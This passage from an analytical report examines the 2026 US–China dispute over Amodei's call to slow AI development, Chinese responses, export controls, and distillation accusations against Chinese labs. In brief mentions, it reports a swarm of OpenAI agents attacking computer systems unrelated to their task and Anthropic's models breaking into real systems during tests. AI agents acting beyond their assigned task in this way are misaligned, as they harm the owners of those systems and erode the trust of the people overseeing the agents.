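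The sources were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a ministry statement, but these officials were worried about security, not Anthropic's profits. Their question about access was reasonable, because a country without Mythos can't use it to repair its own software and may be attacked by someone who has it. Amodei has a similar fear, since both sides think a rival state with a better model could break into their systems. Officials who believe this can still think Anthropic profits from its warnings, but they can't easily dismiss the security argument as a pretext.

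### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that each leading lab admit outside evaluators, that labs in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

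Amodei acknowledged that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China". But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to stop China from getting advanced chips and chip-making machines, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these measures to slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

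On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody, according to an Associated Press report, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, adds that Guo called for open and inclusive AI development. Guo does not allege a commercial motive in either report. Stan writes that the Commerce Ministry also attacked the essay, calling it proof that the US wants "technological hegemony". But the Associated Press links those remarks to a US advisory on distillation from the week before, so Guo's answer is the only official one that was clearly about Amodei.

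Global Times had been harsher the day before. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, keep Washington's monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. It added that excluding China would increase the risk that humans lose control of AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A Western outlet, The Decoder, had already used the phrase about Amodei's June essay, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The phrase fits the coalition he proposed in June, which would share a supply chain closed to adversaries. But the editorial exaggerated his position on governance, since he wanted to include China in the talks while denying it chips.

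Global Times also published three experts' answers in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a slowdown needs China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead.

Anthropic had written in May that talks go best if the US is far ahead. Wanting to negotiate from strength isn't contradictory, but it's hard to see what China would gain from such a deal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the Associated Press what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to chips. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of slowing China to get an agreement that binds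 both countries. That threat works only if Washington is willing to hold back when China agrees. Amodei wanted the American lead to grow during the years he considers decisive, which gives China little reason to slow down. Ding adds that tighter chip controls could make an agreement harder to verify if inspectors had to rely on monitoring built into the chips.

Liu Shaoshan, who heads research on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have a short-term incentive to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. He still thought the long-term risks deserved serious attention. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua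 University pointed to competition from Chinese open-weight models, which challenge Anthropic on cost, performance and appeal to developers. In her view, Amodei wanted to deny Chinese companies American models and technology to protect his company's advantage.

Xin Qiang of Fudan University made a different complaint in the same newspaper that day, telling Chen that Washington was so preoccupied with containing China that it might neglect safety. Chen supported the case for taking safety seriously by citing the US labs' own disclosures, including four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests. Xin's complaint is valid only if at least some of Anthropic's warnings are true.

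### The case for a commercial motive

Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the controls. It sells expensive models in competition with cheap Chinese ones, and the controls make it harder for Chinese labs to train better models and serve more customers. Axios reported in June that investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public later in the year, and a company in that position benefits if buyers think its product matters as much as nuclear weapons. The tests Amodei wants would also affect some of Anthropic's rivals. He has kept asking for them, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing and auditing among the principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay.

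In September, Amodei wrote that labs could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In January 2025 he had denied that export controls were "a way to duck the competition" between the US and China. That denial is harder to accept after the May paper, in which Anthropic looked forward to a world where Chinese firms hardly compete.

However, the timing is evidence against money as the main explanation. Amodei (2025) called for "strong export controls" in a co-written Wall Street Journal article on 6 January 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's V3 was already out, so he may have seen the competition coming, but investors had not yet become alarmed. The 2026 share sale cannot explain why he held the same view well over a year earlier, though it may explain why he and his company repeated it so often.

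Anthropic also gave up revenue in 2025 when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned firms. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate that December, said no other leading AI company had gone so far. OpenAI and Google faced the same Chinese competitors and had as much reason to please Washington, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why only Anthropic turned these customers away. It may have hoped for goodwill from the government in return, as the Fudan scholars would suspect, but the suspension of its models in June suggests it got little.

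Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay. Although they compete with Anthropic, they evidently didn't see the plan as a threat. But they and Anthropic would all gain from rules that keep newcomers out, so the endorsements are weak evidence about whether the leading labs as a group are acting from self-interest.

The controls could be good or bad policy whether Anthropic's motives are sincere or purely commercial. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead at two or three months, down from 12–14 months, although Washington kept tightening the controls over that period. Anthropic would reply that the lead shrank because of smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and that the controls need to be tighter still. If it is right, the lead should grow as Washington closes the loopholes, and the November rule on data centres abroad will be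 an early test.

Zhang (2026), in the ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, offers an explanation for why Chinese analysts talk so much about money. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look at balance sheets and polls to understand American executives and politicians, and often miss sincere conviction. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese man with a long career around AI that Amodei thinks democracy is the better system, that AI will bring enormous power, and that democracies should therefore have it first. He was baffled and asked whether there was really nothing else to it.

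One conversation is weak evidence about a whole profession. Zhang herself thinks the analysts' methods "aren't wrong", and that no business gets as big as Anthropic without attending to its interests. Anthropic could also sincerely believe in tighter controls and profit from them. Censorship may more simply explain why the Chinese press talks about money. Chinese newspapers can't freely discuss Anthropic's main argument, that the Communist Party would use AI for repression, but they can write about Anthropic's prices.

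Zhang's explanation also doesn't fit everyone in China. She finds that Chinese engineers, who know the American labs best, are beginning to think that hostility to China motivates the labs.

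## What Chinese labs and Beijing say about chips and copying

Chinese AI labs rarely comment officially on export controls or on American accusations against them. Most of what the public knows comes from employees' posts, leaked documents and anonymous sources. The Commerce Ministry defends the labs but doesn't say what they have told it. Neither the ministry's denials nor employees' posts commit the companies to anything.

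### What the chip shortage costs the labs

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the clearest statement about chips in July 2024, six months before the dispute with Anthropic began. When a Chinese business publication asked whether he planned to raise money, he answered that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the world's best, twice as much because their model design and training were weaker and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. On that estimate, part of the Chinese labs' disadvantage in 2024 was unrelated to the export controls, but it made the lack of chips more damaging.

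Two years later, Liang told investors that computing power accounted for all the differences in talent, models and applications, according to meeting minutes reported in Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were authentic when Yicai published the article on 23 July 2026. Liang was also raising money at the time, so it suited him to tell investors that DeepSeek lacked hardware rather than ability.

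According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. In the same minutes, Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he did say this, he came close to admitting that DeepSeek gets around the US controls, as Amodei had suspected in January 2025. ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused the funding round, which suggests the minutes are at least partly genuine.

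When the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025, the company replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business. But on 21 February 2026, after launching its GLM-5 model, Zhipu publicly asked Chinese and foreign chip providers for help, as Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Nine days earlier, it had raised the price of its coding subscription by more than 30 percent because demand had grown so fast.

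The controls were one of several causes of Zhipu's trouble. The company admitted that it had released the model too slowly and explained its usage rules badly, and analysts thought it had expanded faster than its operations could handle. But an American company with too many customers can order more Nvidia chips, which the Entity List largely prevents Zhipu from doing.

The most specific estimate concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the worst case, since the November rule on overseas data centres doesn't ban access outright. If the forecast is roughly right, about half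 of Moonshot's pace depends on chips outside China.

State media are more cheerful, saying that American pressure makes Chinese companies more inventive or at least does them no harm. The Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. Chinese models had been used more than American ones there for 19 weeks in a row, and four of the five most popular were Chinese. Many developers evidently like these models, which are often cheap, but the figures don't show how good the models would be if their makers had more chips.

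Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has also been optimistic. In February 2025 he told Xi Jinping that his worries about the controls had eased, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In June he told People's Daily, "Don't worry, China has many advantages" (Caixin Global, 2025). But the controls have helped Huawei as well as harmed it, because Chinese labs buy its chips when they can't get Nvidia's.

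The claim about innovation is partly true. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia had made legal to export by slowing the connections between chips. CSIS points out that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with this weakness, so the controls probably influenced what its engineers invented. But the weakness was still a handicap, and a lab with more efficient methods can still do more with more chips. Liang, whose team is the best example of innovation under the controls, called the bans his main problem at the time.

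### Three accusations of copying

Anthropic made the first large accusation of 2026 on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

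Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through proxy services, which resell access to Western models. One network ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread its requests across several cloud providers. The labs allegedly used scripts to get long, step-by-step answers from Claude, mostly on reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic accepted that distillation in general is "widely used and legitimate", but objected to the false accounts and the evasion of its ban on China. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts, because Anthropic holds the logs.

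Neither Lichtenberg nor Lv and Zhang report any reply from the three labs. MiniMax's shares rose 5.5 percent on the morning of the news, after falling more than 13 percent the day before, so the accusation doesn't seem to have frightened its investors.

DeepSeek had discussed its training data five months earlier, in its paper on R1 in the journal Nature. It wrote that R1's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. The company made this specific statement in its own name, and it is plausible because such text is all over the web. But the statement concerns OpenAI and a model from 2024, so it can't settle whether DeepSeek later used Claude.

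The White House made the second accusation on 22 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Washington doesn't allow Chinese firms to buy, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made that possible, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s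 Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered the accusations sarcastically on X. He wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" and belonged in Guinness World Records. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the post alongside AI experts who called the accusations political and reckless.

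Xian's joke rests on a fair point, since nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in two weeks. But Fable 5 was available before the June suspension as well as after its return around 1 July, so Moonshot had more opportunity than he implied, though not necessarily much more. A lab can also use another model's answers late in training, when most of the work is done. And Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling "US models" in general, which would include the older versions of Claude in Anthropic's February complaint. In his post, Xian didn't address those models or the chips in Thailand.

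On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and warned that the practice was improving China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chen and Li objected that the advisory gave no evidence. They quoted Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said Washington was linking companies' technical work to the Chinese military to justify more sanctions. The Commerce Ministry responded officially the next day.

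### The Commerce Ministry on distillation

The ministry had already defended Moonshot and the other labs on 27 July, when US officials were threatening sanctions. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and had "no legal backing". The ministry made a broader version of Xian's argument, that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones to depend on copying them. It added that "many" US companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese ones. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests.

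The 9 September statement was firmer about distillation itself. It called distillation an essentially neutral technique and a common way for models to learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry now said some US companies had themselves "disclosed" distilling Chinese models, but it didn't name them. It accused Washington of seeking a monopoly in computing power and data. It offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold, but threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

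The ministry was denying that Chinese labs had done something wrong while arguing that everyone does it. The July statement's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also noticed this and thought the ministry had flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models.

The two claims don't contradict each other, since a practice can be common without every company engaging in it. But if distillation is as normal as the ministry says, it would be surprising if no Chinese lab had tried it on the best American models. The July statement is worded more narrowly than the translators' summary. The ministry rejected the charges that Chinese companies *rely* on distillation and steal intellectual property, but it never denied that some of them had distilled an American model, which leaves open most of what Anthropic alleged.

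Neither statement mentions fake accounts, proxy services or Anthropic's terms of use. The ministry insisted that distillation is legitimate, but its opponents had already conceded this. Anthropic had said so in February, Kratsios accepted that some distillation is fair, and even Chen and Li acknowledged that the September advisory called it a legitimate technique.

The ministry's comparison with US companies has the same weakness. Since R1, DeepSeek has published its models under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use them for almost any purpose, so an American company can distil one without lying about who it is. A Chinese lab that wants to distil Claude must get around a ban on Chinese customers and break the terms of service.

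Critics elsewhere had a better argument about double standards. The day after Anthropic's accusation, Lichtenberg described commentators mocking the company, which had itself settled with authors over pirated books. A company that has trained on other people's work without asking is not well placed to complain when others train on its work. The experts in Shen's article added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, "theft" is the wrong word, and the ministry has a point that the charge of stealing intellectual property has no legal basis. But a lab that opens accounts under false names may still be committing fraud or breaking a contract, regardless of who owns the output.

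### Liu Shengyu's post

In the early hours of 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI down, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu posted an essay on WeChat whose title means "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Liu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations efficiently on a chip, and he had written the main one for DeepSeek's new V4.1 model. He expected that within six months or a year, AI would write kernels as well as he could. In most of the essay, he mourns the loss of a craft he loved. Long Yue's article *DeepSeek Core Engineer's Long Essay Goes Viral* includes the full text.

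The passage on Anthropic comes at the end. Liu thought society might be heading for one of two extremes: communism, with plenty for everybody, or the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few technology companies control most resources and ordinary people have only feeble AI. In that world, people would need the strongest AI to rise in society, but only those already at the top would have it. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that. He especially didn't want Anthropic to have the most advanced AI. He said this would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was exaggerating. This was why he had chosen DeepSeek and stayed there.

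Liu doesn't say why Anthropic would be worse than OpenAI, and he doesn't mention chips or export controls. Zhang finds the Hitler comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably considered it a fair answer to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese political system. Liu's fear of exclusion has a basis in Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

Liu's remedy, publishing models' parameters, is less convincing. It does stop a model's maker from deciding who may use it, but hardly anyone owns enough chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3, so most people would still depend on some company's data centre. Liu also considers only companies that hoard AI and not governments, which are Amodei's main worry, possibly because of censorship.

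Liu wrote that if he worked more slowly, or even sabotaged the training, other companies' models would still improve and replace him, so he had to join the "cruel arms race". Amodei had reasoned the same way about the US and China in his ChinaTalk interview, and both men think the race is harmful.

The essay had more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and topped the popular list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Zhang describes the comments as overwhelmingly supportive, with some readers calling Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human". The technology outlet Zimubang, in *"I Want the One Who Overthrows Me to Be Me"*, read the essay as a rebuke to Amodei and Sam Altman for wanting to slow AI down, though Liu hadn't mentioned their proposals. It added that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for those behind. Zimubang also noticed that Liu's ideals match DeepSeek's business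 model perfectly, but treated this as a happy coincidence. Chinese commentators usually take a similar match between Amodei's beliefs and Anthropic's interests as proof of a hidden motive.

Liu tried to calm things down the following evening. He wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, not to compare DeepSeek's openness with Anthropic's unpopularity. He added that his remarks about the future were personal and did not represent his company (Lai Jiaqi, 2026, *"I Don't Want Anthropic to Hold the Most Advanced AI"*).

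By 18 September, DeepSeek had neither publicly supported Liu nor asked him to take the essay down, according to Zhang. The leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors are the closest thing to a view from the company's leadership. ChinaTalk writes that Liang seemed to assume advanced AI would be open, and that its dangers never came up in the four-hour meeting.
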